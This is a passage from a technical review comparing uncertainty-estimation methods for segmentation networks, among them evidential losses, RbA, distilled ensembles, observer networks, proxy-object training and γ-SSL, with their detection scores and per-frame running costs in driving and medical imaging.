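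*Invascal* (Turacan, Reichert and colleagues, 2026) addresses the inflated evidence on familiar classes by splitting the output into a softmax distribution $\pi$, which ranks the classes, and a single non-negative strength $s$, which sets the total evidence, so that $e_k=s\,\pi_k$. Adding the usual one unit per class gives $1-u=s/(K+s)$. Training pushes this value towards $\pi_y$, the probability of the correct class, capped at 0.99 so that the evidence can't grow without limit.

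This design was compared with standard evidential losses on three LiDAR datasets and two networks. On SemanticKITTI with the SalsaNext network, a squared-error loss with a regularisation term lowered mIoU from 59.7% to 46.5%, and the IoU for persons from 63.7% to 3.7%. A loss without that term still lowered mIoU to 47.3%, so regularisation was not the only cause. With the second network on the same dataset, however, two of the three evidential losses beat ordinary training.

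Invascal kept the average mIoU at 53.45%, compared with 53.35% for ordinary training. On Panoptic-CUDAL, a set of rural scans in rain, it lowered the ECE of SalsaNext from 4.8% to 2.8%, compared with 3.9% for 50 dropout passes. It ran at 64.9 frames a second on an RTX 4090 graphics card, against 70.8 for the ordinary network.

These results concern calibration on known classes, and Turacan and colleagues leave unknown objects to future work. Their training target also makes low evidence indicate a likely error, so it no longer separates ambiguous pixels from unfamiliar ones. For example, if the correct class at a kerb has a probability of 0.5, the target for $u$ is also 0.5, even if the network has seen thousands of similar kerbs.

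### Pixels that no region claims

The networks so far classify each pixel or point directly. Mask2Former, a transformer network, instead proposes regions and classifies each region as a whole. It has $N$ learned vectors, called object queries. Query $n$ produces a mask $M_n$, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability $P_{n,k}$ that the region belongs to class $k$. The score of class $k$ at a pixel is

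$$L_k=\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_{n,k}\,M_n$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to 1. If no mask covers a pixel, all of that pixel's scores are close to zero.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most queries specialise in one class. When they kept only the query that specialised in a given class, the network segmented most classes as well as before, though it did worse on rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses. The queries therefore act roughly like separate yes-or-no classifiers, and an unknown object is one that they all reject. The score RbA, short for "rejected by all", is

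$$\mathrm{RbA}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh(L_k)$$

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. A score near zero means there is little evidence that the pixel belongs to any of the classes. An example with four classes shows how RbA differs from the maximum logit.

| Pixel | Class scores $L_k$ | Negative maximum logit | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (0.95, 0.02, 0.01, 0) | −0.95 | −0.77 |
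| Kerb | (0.50, 0.45, 0, 0) | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Object that no class claims | (0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0) | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Object with several weak claims | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10) | −0.20 | −0.69 |

The kerb gets a higher anomaly score than the road with the maximum logit, but not with RbA, which adds the kerb's two moderate scores. This should reduce false alarms along boundaries and in ambiguous backgrounds. But RbA may miss an unknown object that slightly resembles several classes, as in the last row, where the maximum logit would still flag it fairly clearly.

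Nayal and colleagues trained Mask2Former with a Swin-B transformer backbone on Cityscapes and tested it on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 images with varied objects. Without training on proxy unknowns, RbA had an average precision (equivalent to AUPR) of 78.5% and an FPR95 of 11.8%. The maximum logit from the same type of network had 77.3% and 16.9%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has mostly small objects, RbA had 61.0% and 10.6%, compared with 58.5% and 22.1% for the maximum logit. RbA clearly reduced false alarms but improved average precision only slightly. The paper's side-by-side comparison shows a wider gap because it uses an RbA network fine-tuned on proxy unknowns.

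The backbone made a much larger difference than the choice between these scores. With a ResNet-101 in place of Swin-B, RbA's average precision on Road Anomaly fell to 38.1% and its FPR95 rose to 82.7%. That false-alarm rate is higher than the 68.4% listed for maximum softmax probability with a per-pixel ResNet-101 network, although the softmax score's average precision was only 20.6%. A car that cannot run a backbone like Swin-B fast enough may therefore gain much less from RbA.

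## Moving the cost into training: distilled students, observer networks and extra data

Developers can keep a single forward pass per frame and still benefit from an ensemble if they run the ensemble only during training. They can also train a second network to predict the segmentation network's errors, or add training images that teach the network when to be uncertain. All these approaches learn uncertainty from examples, so their value for unknown objects depends on how well that uncertainty generalizes beyond those examples.

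### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. In 2021, Holder and Shafique, in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation*, applied it to the uncertainty of an ensemble:

1. Train 25 DeepLabv3+ networks with a small MobileNet backbone on Cityscapes. Together they form the teacher.
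2. Run the training images through all 25 networks. For every pixel and class, record the mean $M$ and the standard deviation $\Sigma$ of the 25 probabilities.
3. Take one more network of the same kind and replace its output layer with two heads, one for the class probabilities and one for the standard deviations.
4. Train this student to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{dist}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{cls}} + 1.1\,L_{\text{unc}}$$

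The distillation loss $L_{\text{dist}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and $M$. The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy with the annotated labels, and $L_{\text{unc}}$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted standard deviations and $\Sigma$. After training, the vehicle runs only the student and averages its 19 predicted standard deviations at each pixel to get an uncertainty score.

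The student reached an mIoU of 68.1% on Cityscapes, compared with 67.6% for a single ordinary network and 72.3% for the teacher ensemble, so it gained little of the ensemble's extra accuracy. Its average uncertainty of 0.104 was close to the teacher's 0.111, but the averages don't show the large differences between classes.

| Class | Teacher's uncertainty | Student's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.029 | 0.032 |
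| Vegetation | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Bus | 0.155 | 0.100 |
| Truck | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Train | 0.257 | 0.127 |

The student's uncertainty was too high for vegetation and too low for large vehicles. For trains, it was only half the teacher's. Trains are rare in Cityscapes, so they are among the known classes closest to an unfamiliar object.

DUDES (Deep Uncertainty Distillation using Ensembles for Segmentation), a method from 2024, simplifies the target by keeping only the standard deviation of the predicted class, so the student learns one number per pixel instead of 19. The teacher is an ensemble of ten DeepLabv3+ networks with ResNet-18 backbones. On Cityscapes, the student's average uncertainty was within 0.03 of the teacher's for 17 of the 19 classes, compared with 13 for Holder and Shafique's student. The largest gaps were again among trucks, buses, trains and two-wheelers.

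The DUDES student also had a higher mIoU than its teacher (73.8% versus 71.3%), but this advantage came from pretraining, as the student started from ImageNet weights and the teacher's members started from random ones. A single ordinary network that started from ImageNet weights reached 73.7%. When the student started from random weights and trained equally long, it reached only 64.6%.

### What a student predicts on unfamiliar images

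An ensemble computes its members' disagreement afresh for every image, whereas a student learns to predict it from the distillation images. The student's loss does not determine what it should output for an object missing from those images, such as a mattress on the road. If the teacher's members disagreed mostly about thin or distant objects, the student could fit its targets well by assigning high uncertainty only to those. It could then assign low uncertainty to a mattress just ahead of the car, which is neither thin nor distant.

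Both methods also distil on the teacher's training images. The teacher's members have all learned the correct labels for these images, so they disagree less than they would on new ones. Holder and Shafique would have preferred a separate set but considered Cityscapes too small to split. A version of DUDES with a dropout teacher randomly changes the images' colours during distillation so that the student doesn't learn uncertainties that are too low.

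The DUDES student still fell further short of its teacher's uncertainty as artificial fog and rain became heavier. Holder and Shafique tested only whether their student could recognise whole images as unfamiliar, using fog, rain and a different driving dataset. The median uncertainty of an image identified unfamiliar images fairly well, but the maximum was generally lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. This suggests that the student could miss unknown objects, since an object that covers 1% of an image hardly affects the median and would have to show up as a local peak in uncertainty.

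*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) compares a student directly with its teacher on unfamiliar scenes. The teacher was a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-18 backbone, trained on Cityscapes and run with eight dropout passes. The test images came from London, the New Forest in southern England, the Scottish Highlands, and the driving datasets KITTI and BDD. The figures are AUROC for detecting wrongly labelled pixels.

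| Test images | Dropout, predictive entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.727 | 0.755 | 0.697 |
| New Forest | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| Scottish Highlands | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| KITTI | 0.864 | 0.815 | 0.855 |
| BDD | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.761 |

The student stayed close to its teacher on KITTI, which like Cityscapes shows mostly German streets, and fell furthest behind in the Highlands, the place least like Cityscapes. It kept much, but not all, of the teacher's ability to rank errors. Errors here include both pixels of classes outside the Cityscapes list and many ordinary mistakes, so the comparison does not show how well a student copies its teacher on unknown objects alone.

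### ObsNet: a second network that predicts errors

An observer network learns from the segmentation network's actual mistakes instead of an ensemble's disagreement. ObsNet, which Besnier and colleagues introduced in 2021, receives the image $x$ together with the feature maps $\mathrm{Seg}_r(x)$ from several layers of the segmentation network, and estimates the probability that the predicted label is wrong:

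$$\mathrm{Obs}\bigl(x,\mathrm{Seg}_r(x)\bigr)\approx \Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Seg}(x)\neq y\bigr]$$

Developers train the segmentation network in the usual way and then freeze it. They run it on labelled images, mark its prediction at each pixel as right or wrong, and train the observer with a binary cross-entropy loss to predict these marks. The segmentation network's predictions do not change, so adding the observer cannot lower its mIoU.

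In the 2021 experiments, both networks used the Bayesian SegNet architecture, and the observer started from a copy of the segmentation network's weights. Besnier and colleagues removed parts of the observer to see which mattered on CamVid OOD, the street images with pasted animals.

| Observer, trained on unaltered images | FPR95, % | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.2 | 89.1 |
| Without the input image | 57.0 | 88.2 |
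| Small network instead of a full copy | 60.3 | 85.3 |
| Without the internal features | 81.3 | 74.4 |

The internal features matter most by far. The observer's size also matters, which is inconvenient in a vehicle because a full-sized observer needs about as much computation and memory as the segmentation network.

### Creating errors with perturbed patches

An observer has few errors to learn from because the segmentation network labels most training pixels correctly. If 98% of them are correct, an observer that always predicts "correct" is right 98% of the time. Giving errors more weight in the loss helps with this imbalance but doesn't give the observer new kinds of error to learn from.

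Besnier and colleagues therefore create errors with local adversarial attacks. They choose a region of random shape in the image, compute how the segmentation loss changes with each pixel value, and shift every value in the region by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\mathrm{Seg}(x),y)\bigr)\,\Omega(x)$$

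The mask $\Omega$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The frozen network tends to mislabel the altered region, and the observer learns to recognise the features that accompany this failure. Developers can produce as many of these examples as they need, and they alter images only during training.

With these patches, FPR95 fell from 54.2% to 44.6% on CamVid OOD and from 50.1% to 44.7% on the simulated StreetHazards scenes. It fell less on BDD Anomaly, from 62.4% to 60.3%. BDD Anomaly is the only one of the three that consists of real photographs of real unknown objects, so the benefit on an actual road may be small.

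The results depended on the shape of the altered region. In one version of the attack, altering scattered pixels left FPR95 on CamVid OOD at 54.2%, no better than without an attack, and altering the whole image lowered it to 51.9%. Square patches lowered it to 45.5% and random shapes to 44.6%. Besnier and colleagues take this as evidence that compact patches imitate unknown objects.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The attack's changes to pixel values are barely noticeable to a person, whereas a deer on the road is plainly visible. The two have the same effect on the observer only if they disturb the internal features in similar ways, and an object with the same features as road may not disturb them at all. The 2021 scores also count ordinary errors together with unknown objects, so part of the improvement may come from better detection of ordinary errors.

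Developers could instead train the segmentation network on the altered images to make it more robust. When Besnier and colleagues tried this, the network's mIoU on CamVid OOD dropped from 49.6% to 41.6%, a loss that a separate observer avoids.

### One score per object

ObsNet marks outlines and distant objects as uncertain along with unknown objects, because the segmentation network often mislabels them too. In 2022, Besnier and colleagues added a third network, a Mask R-CNN, that finds objects and outlines each with a mask $m_i$. They ignore the classes it predicts, discard very small masks, and average the observer's error map $u$ over each remaining one:

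$$a_i=\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{h,w}u(h,w)\,m_i(h,w)$$

where $M_i$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose a familiar car has an error probability of 0.9 along its outline, which makes up 20% of its pixels, and 0.05 inside. Its score is 0.22. An animal with an error probability of 0.7 throughout scores 0.7, although its highest pixel is lower than the car's. Everything outside the masks, such as the border between road and pavement, no longer counts.

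The next table shows how much the masks improved the pixel scores on CamVid OOD when only the pasted animals count as positive.

| Filter applied to ObsNet's error map | FPR95, % | AUPR, % | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 22.7 | 87.9 |
| Object detector trained on Cityscapes | 31.3 | 49.4 | 92.3 |
| Object detector trained on COCO | 8.7 | 70.1 | 97.3 |
| Perfect masks from the annotation | 1.0 | 90.5 | 99.7 |

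The detector's training data explain much of the difference. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has labels for dogs, horses, sheep and other animals, so a detector trained on it learns to find them. Cityscapes has no animal labels, and the detector trained on it found too few of the pasted animals for an object-level FPR95 to be calculated. When the detector misses an object, the filter also removes any warning ObsNet gave there.

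Good masks were hard to obtain even for familiar objects. The anomalies in BDD Anomaly are motorcycles and trains, which both Cityscapes and COCO label. Mean average precision, which is higher when unknown objects rank nearer the top, was 16.8% with the Cityscapes detector and 20.1% with the COCO detector, compared with 50.7% with perfect masks. These figures exclude objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels.

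### SegWithU: a small head on a frozen medical network

ObsNet needs a second full-sized network. *SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds only a head with about 0.1 million parameters to a frozen network that segments 3D medical scans. The head takes features from three places in the decoder and computes eight numbers, called probes, for every voxel (a 3D pixel). It multiplies the probes by eight fixed patterns of plus and minus signs, turns each result into a small change to the class scores, and measures how much the class probabilities vary across the eight changes.

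With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Raising its score by one increases the probability to 0.95, and lowering it by one reduces the probability to 0.73. With scores of 8 and 0, the same changes give probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9991. The head therefore has to learn larger changes for voxels where the network is confident but likely to be wrong.

The head uses this variation and other signals, including the entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities, to produce two maps. The first, $U_{\text{cal}}$, corrects the confidence by dividing all class scores by $\sqrt{1+U_{\text{cal}}}$, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. The second ranks voxels by how likely they are to be wrong. It is trained on pairs of voxels, with a penalty when a wrong voxel does not rank clearly above a correct one.

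Fu and colleagues tested the head on heart scans (ACDC), brain tumours (BraTS2024) and liver tumours (LiTS), using the DynUNet network. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, in units of $10^{-4}$. This area is the average error rate among accepted voxels as a doctor accepts more of them, starting with the most certain, so lower is better.

| Method | ACDC | BraTS2024 | LiTS |
|---|---|---|---|
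| Temperature scaling | 4.68 | 0.529 | 1.64 |
| ConfidNet | 3.40 | 0.518 | 1.48 |
| DUE (Gaussian-process output layer) | 3.02 | 0.295 | 1.40 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.53 | 0.390 | 0.96 |
| SegWithU | 2.49 | 0.266 | 0.82 |

SegWithU has the lowest value on all three datasets, but some of the differences are uncertain. Its lead over DUE on BraTS2024 was not statistically significant, and LiTS had only ten test scans. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its members trained on separate folds of the data, while SegWithU used a network trained on all of it. Another disadvantage was the ensemble's uncertainty score, mutual information, which Kahl and colleagues found less suited than predictive entropy to detecting failures on familiar data.

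The perturbations seem to help in their own right, since a head that predicted uncertainty directly scored 4.06 on ACDC instead of 2.49 (lower is better). Removing the comparison between pairs had a larger effect, raising the score to 16.75.

Unlike ObsNet, SegWithU does not process the image again. Like several heads on one backbone, it therefore cannot detect an unfamiliar structure whose decoder features match those of healthy tissue. Fu and colleagues did not test scans from unseen hospitals or scanners, so their results concern familiar kinds of error. They recommend setting aside labelled data to train the head.

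### Training for high entropy on borrowed objects

Observers and error-predicting heads train on images that contain only known classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, add images of other objects and train the segmentation network to be uncertain about them. With $q$ classes and class probabilities $f_j$, the loss is

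$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{proxy}}\Bigl[-\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\log f_j(x')\Bigr]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on street scenes. The second is lowest when all classes have the same probability, which is when the entropy is highest. For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, that minimum is $\log 19=2.94$, and the term rises to 7.10 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the others. The setting $\lambda=0.9$ puts most of the weight on the proxy objects.

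The proxy images are 46,751 COCO photographs that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. Chan and colleagues used whole photographs, not objects pasted into streets, and mixed 297 random ones into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images in each round of training. They trained DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet38 backbone for four rounds, while the weaker DualGCN needed 11 rounds and a smaller $\lambda$. They tested both networks on 1,203 photographs of small obstacles on roads (LostAndFound) and 30 Cityscapes images with pasted objects (the validation set of Fishyscapes). The uncertainty score was the softmax entropy of a single pass.

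| Network and test set | AUPR before, % | AUPR after, % | FPR95 before, % | FPR95 after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, LostAndFound | 46 | 76 | 35 | 9 |
| DeepLabv3+, Fishyscapes | 28 | 81 | 18 | 5 |
| DualGCN, LostAndFound | 36 | 51 | 30 | 12 |
| DualGCN, Fishyscapes | 7 | 38 | 46 | 21 |

The large network's mIoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90% to 89%, while DualGCN's fell from 80% to 76%. A car that can run only a weaker network may therefore lose more accuracy from the same training.

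Chan and colleagues also filter out false alarms. They group neighbouring pixels with high entropy into segments, describe each segment by its size, shape and average uncertainty, and use logistic regression to decide whether it is a real object. With an entropy threshold of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the filter cut false alarms on LostAndFound from 8,068 to 290 but increased missed objects from 191 to 308.

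They report that proxy training and the filter together reduced detection errors by 52%. Much of that reduction comes from the filter. At the same threshold, the original network with a filter made 714 errors and missed 302 objects, while the retrained network with a filter made 598 errors and missed 308. Proxy training helped more at stricter thresholds. At 0.5, with the filter in both cases, it reduced missed objects from 686 to 447. They trained the filter on other objects in the LostAndFound test set, so it had more information about that data than it would have about a new road.

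### Whether the training transfers to other objects

Once a network has been trained on a type of object, that object is no longer an unknown unknown, because the network has learned what it looks like even if it has no class name for it. A high score on dogs after training on dogs is therefore little evidence of how the network will handle a fallen satellite dish. As with energy scores trained on proxies, the output for anything unlike both the known data and the proxies depends on how the network happens to generalise.

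Chan and colleagues partly concede the point, describing their test objects as a mix of true unknown unknowns, such as styrofoam and bloated plastic bags, and "known unknowns" that resemble something in the proxy images. The overlap is greatest in Fishyscapes, because its pasted objects come from Pascal VOC and COCO covers all 20 Pascal VOC classes. This may be why AUPR rose more on Fishyscapes than on LostAndFound with both networks, although the two test sets also differ in size and in how their makers added the objects.

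The improvement on LostAndFound is better evidence of transfer, because its road obstacles have less in common with COCO's categories. The LiDAR experiments by Mohan and colleagues also support transfer. Transfer seems to need varied proxies, too. When Chan and colleagues used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as proxies, the networks failed to generalise to either test set. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the proxies' lack of diversity.

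Proxy training may not need to cover every object. If many varied proxies teach the network to be confident only where it finds strong evidence for a known class, it could still assign low confidence to objects that resemble none of them. The results support this for small obstacles on ordinary roads, but they can't establish it for unknown unknowns in general, because the tests contain only objects that somebody thought to include.

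### Learning from unlabelled images

Williams and colleagues avoid choosing objects at all. They record ordinary video in the place where the vehicle will drive, without labelling it or checking what it contains. Such images may include unknown objects, unfamiliar roads and familiar cars in the same scene. The method, called γ-SSL, uses them alongside a labelled dataset:

1. Average the features of each class over the labelled images to get one prototype per class.
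2. Create two versions of an unlabelled image with different colours and crops, segment both, and find the share of pixels that receive the same label in each.
3. Measure each pixel's cosine similarity to its nearest prototype. Set a threshold $\gamma$ so that the share of pixels above it equals the share with matching labels.
4. Train the network to make its predictions for pixels above $\gamma$ more consistent, and leave those below it alone.

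If 80% of pixels keep their label, for example, $\gamma$ marks the 20% with the lowest similarity as uncertain. Repeating these steps draws the certain pixels towards the prototypes, separating them from the uncertain ones. On its own, this training collapses because the network can become almost perfectly consistent by moving all features onto a few prototypes. Williams and colleagues prevent this with extra losses that spread the features and prototypes apart. At run time, the network needs one pass and a comparison with the prototypes.

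The method uses consistency as a proxy for correctness, but the network can label an unknown object consistently and still be wrong. If it labels a horse as vegetation in both versions of an image, those pixels count towards the consistent share. If they also lie close to the vegetation prototype, training will pull them closer and make the network more confident in its mistake. Williams and colleagues show an image in which the method marks a horse on the road as uncertain, but their scores combine unknown objects with errors on familiar classes.

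With Cityscapes as the labelled dataset, γ-SSL detected errors better than any other method in the comparison. Its AUROC was 0.895 in London and 0.880 in the New Forest, while the best dropout scores were 0.755 and 0.774. In the Highlands it reached 0.776, or 0.859 when it trained on London images first, compared with 0.735 for dropout. The comparison favours γ-SSL because it trained on unlabelled images from each test area, so those areas were not entirely unfamiliar to it, while the ensembles and dropout networks trained only on Cityscapes.

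Using more varied labelled images achieved much of the same improvement. When Williams and colleagues replaced Cityscapes with BDD, the AUROC of a ten-network ensemble in the Highlands rose from 0.608 to 0.866. This was slightly higher than the 0.855 of γ-SSL with the London images, although γ-SSL still had a slightly higher AUPR. The ensemble needs ten passes per frame, compared with one for γ-SSL.

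## Running time: what each method costs per frame

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33.3 milliseconds. The segmentation network and its uncertainty method get only part of that time, because the vehicle's computer must also receive and resize the image, track objects and plan the route. If those tasks take 13 milliseconds on the same processor, about 20 remain. A network that needs 14 milliseconds for a forward pass then leaves about 6 for the uncertainty estimate, which is too little for a second pass.

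A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 0.46 metres in 33 milliseconds. Mukhoti and colleagues, who applied the density method DDU to segmentation in 2021, used a much looser limit for real-time latency, around 200 milliseconds, or five predictions a second. The car travels 2.8 metres in that time. In their test, five dropout passes took 1.58 seconds, long enough for the car to travel 22 metres.

### Latency, throughput and spare capacity

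Throughput is the number of frames a system finishes per second, and it can be high even when latency is high too. If each frame passes through two processors in turn, and each takes 30 milliseconds, the system can deliver a result every 30 milliseconds, but each result is 60 milliseconds old. Processing frames in batches has a similar effect. A processor that handles four frames together in 80 milliseconds could finish 50 frames a second. But if frames arrive at 30 a second, the first waits 100 milliseconds for the fourth, so its result is 180 milliseconds old. Latency can be calculated from a published frame rate alone only if the system finished each frame before starting the next.

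Some frames can also be late even when the average time is within the limit. If frame times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 3, about 13% of frames, or four every second, miss the 33.3-millisecond limit. Most published timings are averages. Franchi and colleagues averaged over 100 images in 2022, and Mukhoti and colleagues averaged over ten runs.

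Running the members of an ensemble side by side saves time only if the processor has spare capacity. Let $T$ be the time for one network alone and $u$ the share of the processor that it keeps busy. Then $M$ members need at least

$$T\cdot\max(1,\,Mu)$$

With $u=0.25$, four members could finish in the time of one. With $u=0.9$, they need at least $3.6T$, only slightly less than the $4T$ needed to run them one after another. The members also compete for access to memory, so the real saving is smaller than the calculated one.

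Each ensemble member needs memory for its weights and for the features it computes. The DeepLabV3+ network that Franchi and colleagues timed has 39.8 million weights, which take up 159 MB at four bytes each, so three such networks take up 477 MB. A single layer with 256 features at 256 × 512 locations takes up another 134 MB. Members that run one after another can reuse the feature memory, but members that run at the same time each need their own.

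In 2024, Williams and colleagues timed five networks with ResNet-18 backbones, run one after another on a V100 graphics card. Together, the networks took 37 milliseconds per image when all five stayed in the card's memory and 190 milliseconds when the program loaded them one at a time, so loading probably accounted for about four fifths of the 190 milliseconds.

### Three comparisons on graphics cards

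The table converts the frame rates of Williams and colleagues to milliseconds. All three studies used versions of the DeepLabV3+ network.

| Study, backbone and graphics card | Method | Forward passes | Time per image, ms | Relative to plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franchi and colleagues (2022), ResNet-50, RTX 3090 Ti | Plain network | 1 | 14 | 1.0 |
| | LDU | 1 | 14 | 1.0 |
| | Ensemble | 3 | 56 | 4.0 |
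| | Dropout | not given | 199 | 14.2 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), ResNet-101, Quadro RTX 6000 | Plain network | 1 | 275 | 1.0 |
| | DDU | 1 | 264 | 0.96 |
| | Ensemble | 3 | 876 | 3.2 |
| | Dropout | 5 | 1,577 | 5.7 |
| Williams and colleagues (2024), ResNet-18, V100 | Plain network | 1 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| | γ-SSL | 1 | 5.5 | 0.87 |
| | Ensemble, all in memory | 5 | 36.7 | 5.8 |
| | Dropout | 8 | 51.0 | 8.1 |
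| | Ensemble, all in memory | 10 | 60.1 | 9.6 |

Running times are comparable only within a study. None of the three studies gives the image size next to its times. The plain network took 275 milliseconds in one study and 14 in another. That difference is much too large to come from the backbones alone, so the image size, the software or the part of the work that the researchers timed must also have differed.

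Within each study, single-pass methods took about as long as the plain network, and the time for ensembles and dropout grew roughly in proportion to the number of passes. Whether an ensemble can finish within the time allowed for a frame therefore depends mainly on the network it uses. The five small networks on the V100 missed the 33-millisecond limit by 3 milliseconds. If the time per member stayed the same, four would take about 29 milliseconds and would meet the limit if nothing else needed the card. Two ResNet-50 members would take about 37 milliseconds. The ResNet-101 in the 2021 study would have to run eight times faster for even one pass to meet the limit. Mukhoti and colleagues did not tune their baselines for speed, and their plain network also missed their own limit of 200 milliseconds.

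Some of the running times include more than the forward passes. The ensemble of Franchi and colleagues has three times the weights and training time of the plain network, so it must have three members, but it took four times as long to run. In the same study, an ensemble of three networks that estimate distance took 133 milliseconds, about three times the 45 milliseconds of a single network. The segmentation ensemble's extra time probably went into combining the outputs, because a segmentation network produces a probability for every class at each pixel, while a distance network produces one number.

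Combining the members' outputs can take a noticeable part of the processing time for each frame. For an image of 1024 × 2048 pixels and 19 classes, each member produces 39.8 million probabilities, or 159 MB. Ten members produce 1.6 GB, and reading that much once takes 16 milliseconds at a memory speed of 100 GB a second. Developers can reduce the work by averaging the outputs on the network's coarser grid and enlarging only the result. If that grid has a quarter of the image's height and width, the members produce a sixteenth as much data to combine, although the result differs slightly near boundaries.

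The 199 milliseconds for dropout are harder to interpret because Franchi and colleagues don't state how many passes they used for segmentation. They report using eight for distance estimation, where dropout took 8.2 times as long as the plain network. For segmentation it took 14.2 times as long, so either they used more passes or each pass was unusually slow.

All of these times depend on a powerful graphics card. On a laptop with an M2 Pro processor, the plain network of Williams and colleagues took 654 milliseconds per image, their γ-SSL method took 658 milliseconds, and eight dropout passes took 2.2 seconds. The laptop result also suggests that γ-SSL isn't faster than the plain network, although the V100 figures imply that it is. γ-SSL adds a small projection network and a comparison with class prototypes, so it should be slightly slower.

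### Observers and distilled students

An observer network adds a second pass after the segmentation network's own. Besnier and colleagues reported in 2021 that their observer, ObsNet, was 21 times as fast as 50 dropout passes on an RTX 2080 Ti, with Bayesian SegNet as the segmentation network. If the 50 passes took 50 times as long as one, segmentation and observer together took as long as 2.4 passes. At that ratio, a segmentation network that takes up to 14 milliseconds per frame could run with its observer at 30 frames a second.

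Besnier and colleagues concede that ObsNet's extra computation is "not ideal for real time applications", but describe it as far less than that of dropout or a deep ensemble. This is true of dropout with 50 passes. But their ensemble had only three networks, so ObsNet saved at most a third of the ensemble's computation and about a fifth of its measured running time.

A second processor would double the throughput if it ran the observer on one frame while the first processor segmented the next. Each uncertainty map would still arrive about one pass later than the labels, so planning software would have to wait for the map or act on labels it can't yet check. The observer uses features from several layers of the segmentation network, so it can't finish until that network has nearly finished. The object detector that Besnier and colleagues added in 2022 needs only the image, so it could run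 alongside the other two networks if the hardware could handle all three at once.

A distilled student should take almost exactly as long as an ordinary network. Williams and colleagues don't list a separate time for their student, but it makes one pass and has no second network. Holder and Shafique's student predicts a standard deviation for each of the 19 classes as well as the probabilities. If the last layer computes these from 256 features at 256 × 512 locations, it needs 0.6 billion more multiplications, which would take about 0.1 milliseconds on a processor that sustains ten trillion operations a second.

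### The work inside a single pass

A method with one forward pass may still need a lot of computation after it. Density methods such as DDU compare each location's features $z$ with the Gaussian distribution of every class. Apart from terms that developers can compute in advance, the log-density for class $c$ is

$$-\tfrac12\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the class and $\Sigma_c$ its covariance matrix. With $n$ features, multiplying the matrix by the vector takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the software must repeat this for every class and location. For 256 features, 19 classes and 256 × 512 locations (a quarter of the height and width of a Cityscapes image), the total is

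$$256^2\times19\times256\times512\approx 163\text{ billion}$$

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the processor performs about 327 billion operations. At ten trillion operations per second, this takes 33 milliseconds, which is the entire frame interval.

Developers can reduce this cost considerably, usually by giving up some information.

| Way of scoring the features | Multiplications per frame, billions |
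|---|---|
| Separate full covariance matrix for each class | 163 |
| The same, using triangular factors of the matrices | 82 |
| The same as the first row, on a grid of 128 × 256 locations | 41 |
| The same as the first row, with 64 features | 10 |
| One covariance matrix shared by all classes | 9 |
| Separate variances only, without correlations | 1.3 |
| Cosine similarity to one prototype per class | 0.6 |

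Triangular factors give exactly the same densities with half the work, because half of each factor's entries are zero. The other changes can affect detection. A coarser grid may lose small objects. Reducing 256 features to 64 discards information, and the reduction itself needs about two billion multiplications. A shared matrix treats road and pedestrian features as varying in the same way, and separate variances leave out how features vary together.

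DDU's measured times seem to contradict this calculation, because DDU took 12 milliseconds less than the plain network. An extra step can't make the same network faster, so the difference must come from the measurement. It is larger than the variation of 2 to 3 milliseconds that Mukhoti and colleagues report for each time, and they don't say whether the timed run included the density calculation.

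Even if it did, the calculation would have added little time. They used Pascal VOC photographs, and the pixel positions they mention suggest images about 500 pixels across. With 256 features on a grid of 128 × 128 locations and 21 classes, the densities need 22.5 billion multiplications and about as many additions. At ten trillion operations a second, that takes about 4.5 milliseconds, less than 2% of the plain network's 275, so their experiment could hardly have revealed the difference. The same calculation could take longer than the network itself in a car that combines large images with a small, fast backbone.

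Williams and colleagues leave the density calculation out of their timings. They use the plain network's 6.3 milliseconds for every baseline that scores features or outputs, including one based on Mahalanobis distance (a distance that takes the covariance into account) and one that fits a density. Two of these baselines also have a version that first changes the image slightly in a direction computed from the network's gradients. That version needs a forward pass, a backward pass for the gradients and a second forward pass, so it must take longer than 6.3 milliseconds.

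Methods that add only a simple calculation to the output layer can run almost as fast as the plain network. The evidential LiDAR network Invascal, for example, took about 9% longer per scan than the plain network.

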